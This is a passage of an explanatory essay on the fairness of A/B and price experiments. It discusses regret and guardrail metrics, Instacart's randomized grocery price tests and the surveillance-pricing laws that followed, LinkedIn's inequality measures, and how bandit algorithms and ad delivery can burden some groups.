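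Long-run retention is a less reliable sign that a product benefits its users than it seems. Showing fees late in the purchase did not drive StubHub's buyers away, and people also stay with products because they can't stop using them. Carroll and colleagues warn that optimising for long-term metrics can make matters worse, because a recommender system that can't get someone addicted with a single video might do so over months. A fall in retention is therefore a useful warning, but a company should not treat high retention as proof of benefit, or let software increase it unchecked.

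A company can also measure regret by asking customers directly. A week after a purchase, the shop could ask buyers from each group whether they would make the same choice again. If 10% say no after using the plain page and 20% after using the page with a timer, the shop needs only about 150 to 200 answers per group to detect the difference, which makes regret one of the few measures of harm that are practical for a startup.

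For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on the service next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers are imperfect evidence, because a product that changes people's tastes may also change what they approve of. Companies may also dislike the answers, since some users will say they want to spend less time on the service.

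A startup can also test for manipulation by telling people about the influence and seeing whether it still works. Suppose a shop's offer ends tonight but returns every month. The shop could show one group an accurate timer and another the same timer with a note about next month's sale. If the note eliminates the extra sales from the timer, those sales came from people who thought this was their only chance. A useful feature usually passes this test. A customer who learns that the shop displays delivery dates because they raise sales will still want to know when her parcel will arrive.

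These measures protect customers only if they can stop a version from being released. If a company adds regret to the formula that its software maximises, a version that causes more regret can still score higher by earning more revenue. Regret works better as a guardrail metric, which means the company sets a maximum share of buyers who regret their purchase in advance and drops any version that exceeds it, however much that version earns.

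## Different prices and opportunities assigned by chance

A price test can be unfair without manipulating anyone. Suppose a software startup charges a randomly chosen half of its new customers $10 a month and the other half $12, to learn which price earns more. Both groups see the price clearly, and nobody rushes them. But two people who sign up on the same morning can pay different amounts for the same product, a difference of $24 a year.

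In a price test that randomly charges half the customers 20% more than the rest, every customer has the same chance of getting the lower price, regardless of income, address or race. People who defend random price tests tend to cite this equal chance, while those who object point out that some customers still end up paying more.

### The argument for a price lottery

The startup could have charged everyone $12, and few people would have called that unfair. A customer who is randomly assigned the $12 price is no worse off than if everyone had to pay it, and her price was set by chance, not by anyone's judgement of what she can afford. This reasoning applies Michelle Meyer's argument for A/B tests to prices.

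The economist Brian Albrecht (2025) argues in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination* that consumers do better when prices vary at random than when they stay fixed at the same average. Suppose a woman buys 10 − p boxes of cereal a year when a box costs p dollars. Economists measure her benefit as the difference between what the boxes are worth to her and what she pays, which here is (10 − p)²/2. At a steady $5, she gains $12.50. If the price is $4 half the time and $6 the other half, she gains $18 or $8, an average of $13. She gains 50 cents more on average because she buys more when cereal is cheap and less when it is expensive.

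The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the average price stays the same. A company that tests prices may try only higher ones. Albrecht also acknowledges that the calculation leaves out risk aversion, people's dislike of not knowing what they will pay.

The benefit also disappears when people can't change how much they buy. A parent who needs one tin of infant formula a week pays $4 some weeks and $6 others, an average of $5, and gains nothing from the variation. If the parent's budget is tight, the $6 weeks may hurt more than the $4 weeks help. Random pricing is easier to accept for a photo app, because someone charged the high price can do without it.

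The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery is a fair way to allocate something when people have equal claims to it and there isn't enough for everyone, such as the last place at a school. A low price is not scarce in this way. The startup could charge everyone $11, so it can't claim that fairness required a lottery. It uses the lottery to gather information, and has to show that the information is worth the inequality.

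Bad luck in random assignment matters less if people are reassigned often. Someone who pays too much for bread this week may pay too little next week, and over a year the differences largely cancel. But testing software normally keeps each customer in the same group from one visit to the next, so a single random assignment can determine the price she pays until the test ends.

Secrecy also weakens the argument. People who buy raffle tickets know they are in a raffle and can often watch the draw. A customer in a secret price test has to trust that it was random, and she can't respond by waiting, shopping elsewhere or asking for the lower price. Companies keep price tests secret partly because customers who knew about them would reload the page to look for a better offer, which would spoil the test. But this also shows that customers would object to the higher price if they knew about the lower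 one.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart lets people order groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a startup whose software tests prices on shoppers and helps retailers choose new prices. Instacart told retailers that the software could increase sales by 1% to 3%. According to Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, Instacart said on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible.

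Groundwork investigated the tests with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news outlet. In September 2025 they asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time, and to send screenshots of the prices. They did this for three Safeway and two Target stores. Of the 437 people who took part, many sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong size of box, which left 193 usable submissions.

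Instacart offered 74% of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for any given item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all shoppers belonged to one of seven such groups. This looks like a planned experiment, since prices that happened to change during the session would not have divided shoppers so neatly.

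The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income, though with 193 people they could have missed a small one. They also did not ask the Safeway shoppers how often they had used Instacart, so they could not check whether that affected prices there. Still, the results are consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random.

The study can't show whether the tests made groceries more expensive overall. At the Seattle store, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest price, while 8% saw it at $3.99. If the normal price was $4.89, Instacart gave a minority a discount, but if it was $3.99, Instacart charged nearly everyone more. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price, but the researchers had no record of that price.

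### The $1,200 estimate

Many critics of Instacart focused on money. Groundwork calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The figure is based on Instacart's estimate that such a household spends $17,424 a year on groceries, 7% of which is $1,220.

This compares a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. It would be right for a household that stayed in the highest-priced group all year. But each volunteer took part in only one session, so the investigation did not measure whether anyone stayed in the same group over time.

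Suppose instead that Instacart assigned prices at random again every week, giving each household an even chance of paying the lowest price or 7% more. The average household would then pay about $610 a year more than if it always got the lowest price. Luck would mostly even out over 52 draws, and about 95% of households would end up within $170 of that average. Households at opposite ends of that range would differ by roughly $330.

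The $1,200 is therefore close to the worst case for a household that does all its shopping through Instacart. Instacart could have shown how realistic that figure was by publishing how long shoppers stayed in each group. The calculation also shows why a company should limit the length of a price test or reassign customers during the test.

### What Instacart said and changed

Instacart replied that the tests were "limited, short-term, and randomized" and used no personal or demographic data. It said they were therefore not surveillance pricing, which means setting a person's price using their personal data. The company also said that only 10 retailers took part, that retailers set their own prices, and that shops have always tested prices.

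Shops have indeed tested prices, but usually by charging everyone in one branch the same price and comparing branches, so customers can see what others pay. Instacart's claim that retailers set the prices did not hold for Target, which said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and tested how large to make that charge.

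Some of the variation was in the discounts Instacart advertised to shoppers. At one Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but Instacart told some shoppers that the original price was $5.29 and others that it was as much as $5.59. Unless those shoppers really had faced different prices before, at least some of them got false information about their savings, which is unacceptable even if everyone had an equal chance of getting it.

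Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out. It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. It still lets retailers and food brands test promotions and discounts, which it calls standard practice.

A discount test is more like a price test than it sounds. If half of shoppers get $1 off a $5 box of cereal, they pay $4 and the others pay $5, just as they would in a price test. People expect some shoppers to get coupons that others don't, and a discount can't push anyone above the regular price. But that limit protects customers only if the shop doesn't raise the regular price to make room for discounts. Instacart also told Groundwork that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts, so these offers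 may be less random than the price tests were.

In a survey of 2,240 US adults, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge different users different prices for any reason (Faye James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). "Any reason" includes student discounts, which most people seem to accept, so the survey doesn't show how many object to random price tests in particular.

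### Where the inquiries stand

According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Instacart a civil investigative demand (a binding request for information) about Eversight. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC in December 2025 was about delivery charges and subscriptions. In October 2026 the agency ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices within 45 days of receiving the order. The orders are part of a general study, and the FTC has announced no findings against any of the nine. One of the others, DoorDash, has agreed to buy Instacart for $17 billion, according to CBS News' *DoorDash gobbles up Instacart in $17 billion deal*.

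In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent Instacart a letter about its price tests. *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (Godoy, 2026) reports that her office asked for the company's pricing agreements and an explanation of how it had chosen which customers to include. Her office also objected that Instacart's notice about algorithmic pricing did not appear on the pages that show prices, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*. Instacart said it was complying fully with the law. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome.

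### LinkedIn and people's jobs

Companies can also distribute opportunities at random in a test, and opportunities are harder to refund than money. Over five years, the professional network LinkedIn ran experiments on more than 20 million users in which it randomly varied the new contacts recommended by its People You May Know feature. Some users saw more people they were closely connected to, and others saw more distant acquaintances, whom sociologists call weak ties.

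In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues from LinkedIn and several universities used the data to test a 1973 theory that people often find jobs through weak ties. During the experiments, users made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties helped people change jobs, but only up to a point. Contacts who shared a moderate number of connections with the user helped more than close contacts or near-strangers did. In less digital industries, strong ties were more useful.

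The version of the software that people happened to get therefore affected their chances of finding work. In Natasha Singer's 2022 *New York Times* article on the study, Michael Zimmer, who studies the ethics of data research at Marquette University, objected that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others. He said researchers should consider such long-term consequences. Rajkumar, who worked at LinkedIn, replied that the study had not put anyone at a disadvantage in finding a job.

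That reply is true only before assignment, when users had equal chances of getting each version and LinkedIn didn't know which would help them most. But the study's main finding is that the versions had different effects, so some users ended up with worse prospects than others, though nobody can identify them.

LinkedIn has a better defence because it had to recommend someone, and nobody had strong causal evidence about which contacts lead to jobs (research ethicists call this kind of uncertainty equipoise). Its users could also benefit from the answer, whereas a shop that learns how much people will pay for eggs mostly benefits itself.

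People change jobs only a few times in a decade, so bad luck in an experiment like LinkedIn's doesn't average out as it does with weekly grocery shopping, and a missed job can affect someone's pay for years. The researchers also worked out the effect on jobs only after the tests, too late to protect people in a worse version. With 20 million users, LinkedIn had enough data to check for this while the tests were running.

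A startup's experiment may have too few participants to detect serious harm to some of them. Suppose a marketplace with 500 freelancers tests a new way of ranking them in search results. If it leaves half of them under each ranking for two months, some may struggle to pay their rent, but their number could be too small to show up as a significant difference. The firm could instead switch every freelancer between the two rankings each week, so that all spend the same time under each. Clients won in one week may come back in the next, which makes the rankings harder to compare, but nobody has to bear the worse ranking for the whole test.

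### Making the outcome more equal

The simplest remedy for unequal prices is a refund. In 2000 Amazon sold DVDs at randomly varied prices, and after customers complained, it refunded an average of $3.10 to each of 6,896 buyers. A company can plan such refunds from the start. Customers decide whether to buy at the price on the page, and when the test ends, the company refunds the difference to everyone who paid more.

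The cost of refunding the price difference is modest for a small firm. If the startup with the $10 and $12 prices converts 5% of visitors at $10, it earns the same revenue at $12 with a rate of 4.17%. Detecting that drop takes about 11,000 visitors per group, by the rule of thumb in the first section. About 460 people would buy at $12, so refunding each of them $2 for one month's subscription would cost about $920. A refund doesn't help people who left because $12 was too much, but the firm can email those whose addresses it has and offer them the lower price.

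Another approach is to charge everyone $10 one week and $12 the next. Customers who buy at the same time then pay the same price, and anyone can see what it is. Weeks differ for other reasons, such as holidays, so the firm needs to alternate several times before it can trust the result. With either approach, a startup with 200 visitors a day would need about 110 days to get 22,000 visitors, so it should consider whether it needs the result enough to wait that long. It might learn enough to choose a price by interviewing a dozen customers.

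### The pricing laws of 2025 and 2026

Public anger about grocery prices has helped produce a series of laws on surveillance pricing. The table lists the main ones in and around New York, and Maryland's, as of early December 2026.

| Law | Where it applies | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure law | Most businesses, but not insurers or many financial firms | Label prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | In force since November 2025 |
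| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services | No use of personal data to raise a customer's price | In force since October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services; other firms have a lighter duty | No surveillance pricing; other firms must disclose increases | Starts July 2027 |
| New Jersey Fair Price Protection Act | Groceries, including household and beauty products | No prices based on personal data | Signed July 2026; mostly starts August 2027 |
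| New York One Fair Price Act | Businesses across the state | No surveillance pricing | Passed in June 2026; awaiting the governor |
| New York City Int. 891 | Goods and services in the city | No surveillance pricing | Passed in November 2026; awaiting the mayor |

*Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* (Yang) compares the New York, Maryland and Connecticut laws, and *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Tonsager) summarises the New Jersey act. Seattle also passed a ban in October 2026, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026).

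New York's disclosure law requires a notice near the price that reads, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Retailers challenged the law in federal court on free speech grounds, but it survived, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). The state's newer bill would replace disclosure with a ban. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. If she signs, a first violation could cost a company up to $5,000 and each later one up to $20,000, or its profits from the violation if those are higher, according to ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*.

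New York City Council passed its own ban, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), by 44 votes to 5. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1,000 per violation and allows genuine discounts. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the bill as introduced was so broad that it would ban ordinary personalised discounts that make groceries cheaper.

### Whether a random test falls outside them

All six measures mainly concern personal data, and none of the available texts and summaries mentions random price tests. The bans and New York's current label should not apply to a shop that changes its price for everyone each week, or that charges different prices in different branches for reasons unrelated to who shops there, because neither practice uses personal data to set prices.

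A typical online test is less clear, because the software has to recognise each customer to keep showing her the same price. It usually takes her account number or a code stored on her device, scrambles it into what looks like a random number, and uses that to assign the price. The company learns nothing from this number about what she can afford. But New York's disclosure law, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as anything that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a specific consumer or device", which includes an account number.

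The definition in the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) is similar. The version that left committee a month before the governor signed the act covers information that is reasonably linkable to an identifiable consumer, and it prohibits any strategy that varies grocery prices "based, in whole or in part, on personal data". Read literally, this prohibition could include a random test that uses account numbers.

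Lawmakers seem more likely to have wanted a narrower reading. When the New Jersey Governor's Office announced the state's act, it said the act targets prices that depend on what an algorithm predicts a shopper will or can pay. Assigning prices at random involves no such prediction. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* reports that New York's attorney general has likewise said the state's disclosure law applies when an algorithm uses a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to inform prices. New York's law also covers only "dynamic pricing", defined as pricing that fluctuates depending on conditions, so it may not cover a test price that stays fixed for each customer. A court could still go by the definition of personal data, so a company that relies on the narrower reading takes a risk.

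The new state bill may apply more broadly. Its sponsors, quoted by PYMNTS, say it would require disclosure of "non-personal automated pricing systems". An earlier draft, New York State Senate's *S. 8623--A*, also changed the definition of dynamic pricing to include prices that fluctuate automatically because of an algorithm, whether or not they depend on conditions. A company might then have to tell customers about a random test even if it used no personal data, depending on what counts as fluctuating.

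Instacart's tests helped build support for these bans, but on the narrower reading, the bans would not have stopped what Instacart says it did. Shoppers objected to paying more than someone else for the same eggs, while the laws mostly address the reason for the difference. Senator Chuck Schumer came closer to addressing the complaint when he asked the FTC to require a prominent on-screen label whenever a company places customers in a price test, as Mintz reports. General consumer-protection law may also apply to a test that misleads people.

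These laws can apply to small firms. New York's disclosure law has no exemption for them, though before enforcing it the attorney general must send a warning and allow time to fix the problem. Maryland exempts food shops under 15,000 square feet but covers food delivery startups of any size.

A startup can also move from random to personalized pricing unintentionally. Suppose its software begins by randomly testing prices of $10 and $12, detects that returning customers usually accept $12, and starts showing them that price. The software is now using their purchase history to set their price, so customers no longer have the equal chance that justified the original test. A founder can prevent this by keeping customer data out of the pricing software and storing the rule that assigned each price. That record would also let the firm answer the question New York asked Instacart about how it chose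 its customers.

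## Groups harmed by changes that help the average user

Giving everyone the same version of a product can still be unfair, because a change that helps most people may hurt the rest. For example, a redesign might save most people a few seconds but keep crashing on older phones. Suppose it is worth +2 to 90% of users and −10 to the other 10%, on whatever scale the company uses. The average change is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the company launches it.

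### Why a small firm may not notice

A firm that knew which users to look at would easily detect a harm this large, but milder harm is much harder to detect. The shop in the first section needed 30,400 visitors per version to detect a half-point change in its purchase rate. Suppose a new page raises the rate from 5% to 5.6% for nine in ten visitors but lowers it from 5% to 4.5% for the rest, who find the layout confusing. The average rises by about half a point, which the shop can detect. To detect the half-point fall, it needs 30,400 visitors per version from the smaller group. Because that group is only a tenth of all visitors, the total sample has to be ten times as large. At 1,000 visitors a day, a two-month test would have to run for twenty months.

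The shop may also not know which group to check. Checking many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many useless changes does, and using a stricter threshold to reduce them requires even more visitors.

An average doesn't always hide gains for some users and losses for others. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor in which a filter for offensive content had no average effect on what people did. The researchers divided the 100,000 participants in one trial by how often they visited, whether they posted and whether they had recently seen offensive comments. They found no strong evidence that the filter helped some groups and hindered others. Few startups have enough users to run the same check.

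### LinkedIn's inequality measure

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn looks for unequal effects without first deciding which groups to compare. They use the Atkinson index, which economists developed to measure income inequality:

A = 1 − [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε))/n]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

Here x₁ to xₙ are the users' outcomes, such as number of visits, and x̄ is their average. The parameter ε, which can't be 1 in this formula, sets how much weight to give to inequality. The index is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and rises as outcomes become less equal.

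With ε at 0.5, the Atkinson index is calculated by averaging the square roots of users' outcomes, squaring that average, dividing it by the ordinary average outcome and subtracting the result from 1. If two users have outcomes of 1 and 9, the square roots are 1 and 3. Their average is 2, and its square is 4. The ordinary average is 5, so the index is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If both users have outcomes of 4, the index is 0.

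The method then multiplies the total by 1 − A. The unequal pair scores 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the equal pair scores 8 × 1 = 8, so they rank equally. Someone who accepts this value of ε would give up a fifth of the total to have the rest shared equally.

Choosing ε is a value judgement, and LinkedIn's researchers suggest making it through hypothetical choices. They ask people to imagine running a site with a million weekly visits, 95% of them from half the users, and to decide how many visits they would give up to bring that share down to 70%. By the formula, accepting a fall to about 750,000 weekly visits corresponds to an ε of 0.5.

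The index can score a change like the one that opened this section as an improvement even when it halves some people's use. If everyone starts with 20 visits a month and the change leaves 90% with 22 and 10% with 10, the result is equivalent, with ε at 0.5, to 20.6 visits each. If everyone starts with 10, the same gains and losses leave a tenth of them with none, and the equivalent falls to 9.7. The company has to decide separately how much harm to any one user it will accept.

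The index also compares distributions without tracking which users moved up or down. A fault that drives away some of the heaviest users can lower the index, which looks like progress if the company ignores total visits. Visits measure use, which may not be the same as benefit.

A test can also reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the whole site. Suppose LinkedIn leaves its least active members out of a test, and the change helps moderately active members but not the most active ones. The participants become more equal, but the least active members fall further behind. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore combine the test results with data on everyone left out, to estimate the effect on the whole membership.

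### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn applied the index to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Each month a team picked the experiments that had increased or reduced inequality the most and discussed them with the employees responsible. Many of the effects were unintended.

Changes that had no effect on average often still affected some users. One attempt to promote a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and an app for slow connections helped the least active members most. Instant notifications about new jobs raised engagement more among poorly connected members, who were less likely to hear about jobs from people they knew.

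The paper gives examples rather than totals, so it doesn't show how common harmful tests were. But a startup can act on the finding about speed without running a test, by using its own product on an old phone with a poor connection.

### Comparing men and women

A later LinkedIn method compares groups that the company names in advance. Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, call it the deviation from equal representation, or DER. For k groups, it is

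D = k/(k − 1) × Σ(sᵢ − 1/k)²

where sᵢ is one group's average outcome divided by the sum of all the groups' averages. With two groups, this is the square of the gap between their shares. If men view 6 jobs each on average and women 4, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and D is 0.04. A change that adds 1.1 views for men and 0.9 for women lowers D to about 0.034, because the groups are now closer in proportion, although men gained more. Cutting men's views to 4 would bring D to zero without helping anyone, so a company should look at what happened to each group as well.

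In simulations of 1,000 tests, LinkedIn's alerts based on DER produced no false discoveries, while directly comparing two groups' percentage gains had a false discovery rate of 80.9%. The DER alerts still caught 73.9% of the real differences, and the direct comparison caught 78.3%.

In 2021 LinkedIn ran more than 100 experiments meant to make the site more valuable to members, and excluded 2% of members from all of them for comparison. The DER system flagged the experiments' combined effect on the balance between men and women. A search across 15 characteristics traced the difference to members who had been inactive. The changes brought inactive men back more often, while inactive women visited less. By January 2022 the gap had narrowed and was no longer clear.

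Friedberg and colleagues warn that different preferences or wider social differences could explain such a gap, so an alert is a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness. The case also shows that holdouts can protect users by revealing harm that adds up over more than 100 small changes and that no single test would detect.

### How software separates people without knowing their race or sex

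A contextual bandit, which picks a version for each user from data about that user, can treat groups differently even without data on race, sex or age, because other data can stand in for these. Suppose 80% of a shop's younger customers use phones and 80% of its older customers use computers. If the software learns to show a discount only on phones, 80% of younger customers will get it, but only 20% of older ones.

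Small groups also get worse predictions. By the rule of thumb, telling a 5% purchase rate from a 6% rate takes about 15,200 users. If a group makes up 2% of visitors, getting that many users from the group takes about 760,000 visitors, and until then the software may rely on what works for everyone else.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that an existing model at the travel site Booking.com, which predicted how much a free benefit would raise each user's chance of booking, made larger errors for small countries than for large ones. A test measured the actual effects by offering the benefit in 18.5 million user sessions and withholding it in another 18.5 million. The model's average predictions for each country varied much less than the measured effects, because the model had pulled its estimates towards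 the overall average. For the five largest countries, which supplied over 75% of the data, the errors stayed within one standard deviation of the measured effects, but for the smallest they ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations.

Some of that spread is noise in the small countries' own results, so correcting each prediction in full can make it less accurate. Persson and colleagues instead correct only a fraction of the error, b²/(b² + σ²), where b is the model's estimated error for that country and σ is the uncertainty in that estimate. If b and σ are equal, they correct half. Booking.com left out countries with fewer than 10,000 observations, and many startups have fewer users than that in total.

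The choice of metric can also favor some groups over others. Suppose a tenth of customers spend $100 a month and the rest spend $10. A new page raises spending by 10% among the big spenders and lowers it by 10% among everyone else. Average revenue per customer rises by 10 cents, since 0.1 × $10 is more than 0.9 × $1, even though nine-tenths of customers find the page worse. Similarly, *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a healthcare algorithm that used past costs as a proxy for patients' needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients.

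### The job advertisement that fewer women saw

The best-known early case involved an advertisement for careers in science and engineering, described in *Algorithmic Bias* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). The advertiser ran it in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both men and women, but over 20% more men than women saw it.

The disparity arose because advertisers compete to reach younger women, which makes it more expensive to show them ads. Software that tries to get the most views for its budget therefore shows the ad to men, even if nobody involved has a view about who should become an engineer. Catherine Tucker explained in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that women cost more to reach because they generally make more of a household's purchasing decisions. She expected the same problem with ads for housing, insurance and healthcare.

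Later tests found larger gaps. The campaign group Global Witness posted real job ads on Facebook without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of viewers of an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of viewers of one for nursery nurses. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto reported for CNN. That October, France's rights watchdog found indirect discrimination, but Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

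A startup has little control over how a platform delivers its ads, but it can check who saw them. If it is hiring and nearly all the viewers are men, it can also advertise elsewhere.

### Who bears the cost of learning

To find out whether a version is bad, a company has to show it to someone. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, prove that software that minimizes the total loss from these trials can make one group bear all of it. In their example, a member of group A loses 0.5 each time they are given a poor option, and a member of group B loses 0.7. The total loss is lowest when the software learns from group A alone, so group B benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss.

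In a simulation with 3,000 users, a standard algorithm almost stopped trying the poor option on group B after about 200 users. An algorithm that shared the burden had a total cost only 4.7% higher. A shop that counts revenue loses less money when it misses a sale to a small spender than to a big one, so its poorest customers may be the cheapest to experiment on.

The fairer algorithm calculates what each group gains from learning together with the others instead of alone. It maximizes the product of these gains, so an outcome in which one group gains nothing scores zero. Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who had taken warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely. Under the policy that maximized the total gain, one racial group gained 69.2 units from shared learning and another gained 7.6. The fairer policy changed these gains to 49.4 and 24.6,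 and the total gain across all three racial groups fell by 0.8%.

Data from a majority can also make a minority worse off. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical app that sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can reach only the bottom one, but a few can use either. The app soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who can use either over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. The majority's data therefore harms those drivers if the bottom bridge is slower and helps them if it is faster.

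Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always achieve the better of these two outcomes. The problem nearly disappears if users are varied enough that their ordinary use supplies data on every option. The app can then always recommend the route that currently looks best, without experimenting on anyone.

Experiments can also harm early customers while helping later ones. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who can see what others tried and how it turned out can avoid nearly all the losses that come from learning what works. A startup's later customers benefit in this way because the early ones have already put up with the failed versions. A founder could reasonably give those early customers a discount or some free months in return.

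### What fairness constraints guarantee and cost

Many "fair" bandit algorithms guarantee each option a minimum share of users. This protects the options, which makes sense when they are job applicants or sellers who want to be seen, but it doesn't protect customers when the options are two checkout pages.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, study a rule that does protect users. It requires people with similar characteristics to have similar chances of getting each version:

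|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here p(x) is the chance that someone with characteristics x gets a particular version, and L sets how strict the rule is. If L is 5 and two loan applicants are 0.01 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points. Without the rule, software might always approve one and always reject the other because they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. The rule makes the chance of approval change gradually instead, although one applicant may still be approved and the other rejected by luck.

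Under the rule, some people near the old cut-off get the version with the lower expected reward, and the software takes longer to learn the best fair policy. Without the rule, the reward lost during learning typically grows in proportion to √T over T users. With the rule and four characteristics, it grows in proportion to T^(2/3), and more characteristics make it grow faster. For a million users, that is a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra loss when distance is the sum of the differences in each characteristic.

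The rule's protection depends on which customers count as similar. If the measure of similarity includes past spending, rich and poor customers count as very dissimilar, so the software may treat them very differently.

Gan and colleagues, some of whom work at the video company Kuaishou, guarantee each version a minimum share of the users in every group. This lets the company learn something about every group, but it also means that some people get the worse version. If the minimum is 20% and one version is bad for older users, at least a fifth of them can be expected to get it until the test ends.

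Gan and colleagues' method limits the average chance of choosing the wrong version for a group, weighting each group by its size. Under a limit of 5%, the method could choose wrongly every time for a group that makes up 5% of users, provided it made no mistakes about anyone else. A company that wants to protect small groups needs a separate limit for each. Gan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

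For most startups, an ordinary A/B test with an equal split is a better choice. It shows each version to half of every group, so no group is more likely than another to get a harmful version, and the firm can end the test on a fixed date.

### Checking for harm without collecting sensitive data

To find out whether a change hurts a particular ethnic group, a company apparently has to know its users' ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage it from collecting. Collecting it carries serious risks because stored data can leak, and a later employee could use it to target the people it was meant to protect. Persson and colleagues note that Booking.com doesn't collect race or nationality, and that even learning users' countries means asking them or guessing. LinkedIn's system compared only men and women because it lacked data on other gender identities.

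Leaving out data on disability and ethnicity doesn't remove the harm, though a company can do some checks without it. The Atkinson index needs only each user's outcome, and the company can also compare users by device, connection speed or how often they visit. These checks can show that a change hurts some people, but may not reveal that most of them are disabled or from one ethnic group.

Guessing people's characteristics is a poor solution. Suppose software guesses which of two equally large groups each user belongs to and is right 80% of the time. The measured gap between the groups will be only 60% of the real one, because each guessed group includes people from the other group, so detecting it takes nearly three times as many users. The guesses are also sensitive data, with errors that users can't correct.

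A better approach is for the firm to ask volunteers, explain why it is asking, and keep their answers away from the software that chooses versions. The firm can delete the answers once it has checked the result. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the check can miss some harms.

A small firm may learn more by watching people use the product than by running an experiment. If a fault affects 30% of blind customers, watching ten of them gives the firm a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. This doesn't require a database of customers' disabilities or a statistically significant result.

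### What early users can and cannot show

A startup's first users are often its founders' friends, people who enjoy new technology, or whoever clicked on an ad. A test can show which version worked better for these users, but not how either version will affect people who join later.

Even among existing users, a short test gives too much weight to frequent visitors. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a site with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test will include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. Running the test longer reduces this bias only slowly, since someone who visits on one day in twenty has about a 30% chance of appearing in a one-week test and 51% in a two-week test. Infrequent visitors may be the people who find the product hardest to use.

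*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests by advertisers and found that the two versions of an ad often reached different kinds of people. Meta's software is designed to show each ad to the people most likely to respond, so when a startup tests two slogans this way, a difference in response may come from the audiences rather than the slogans. Choosing to reach as many people as possible, instead of as many buyers, should reduce the difference between the audiences.

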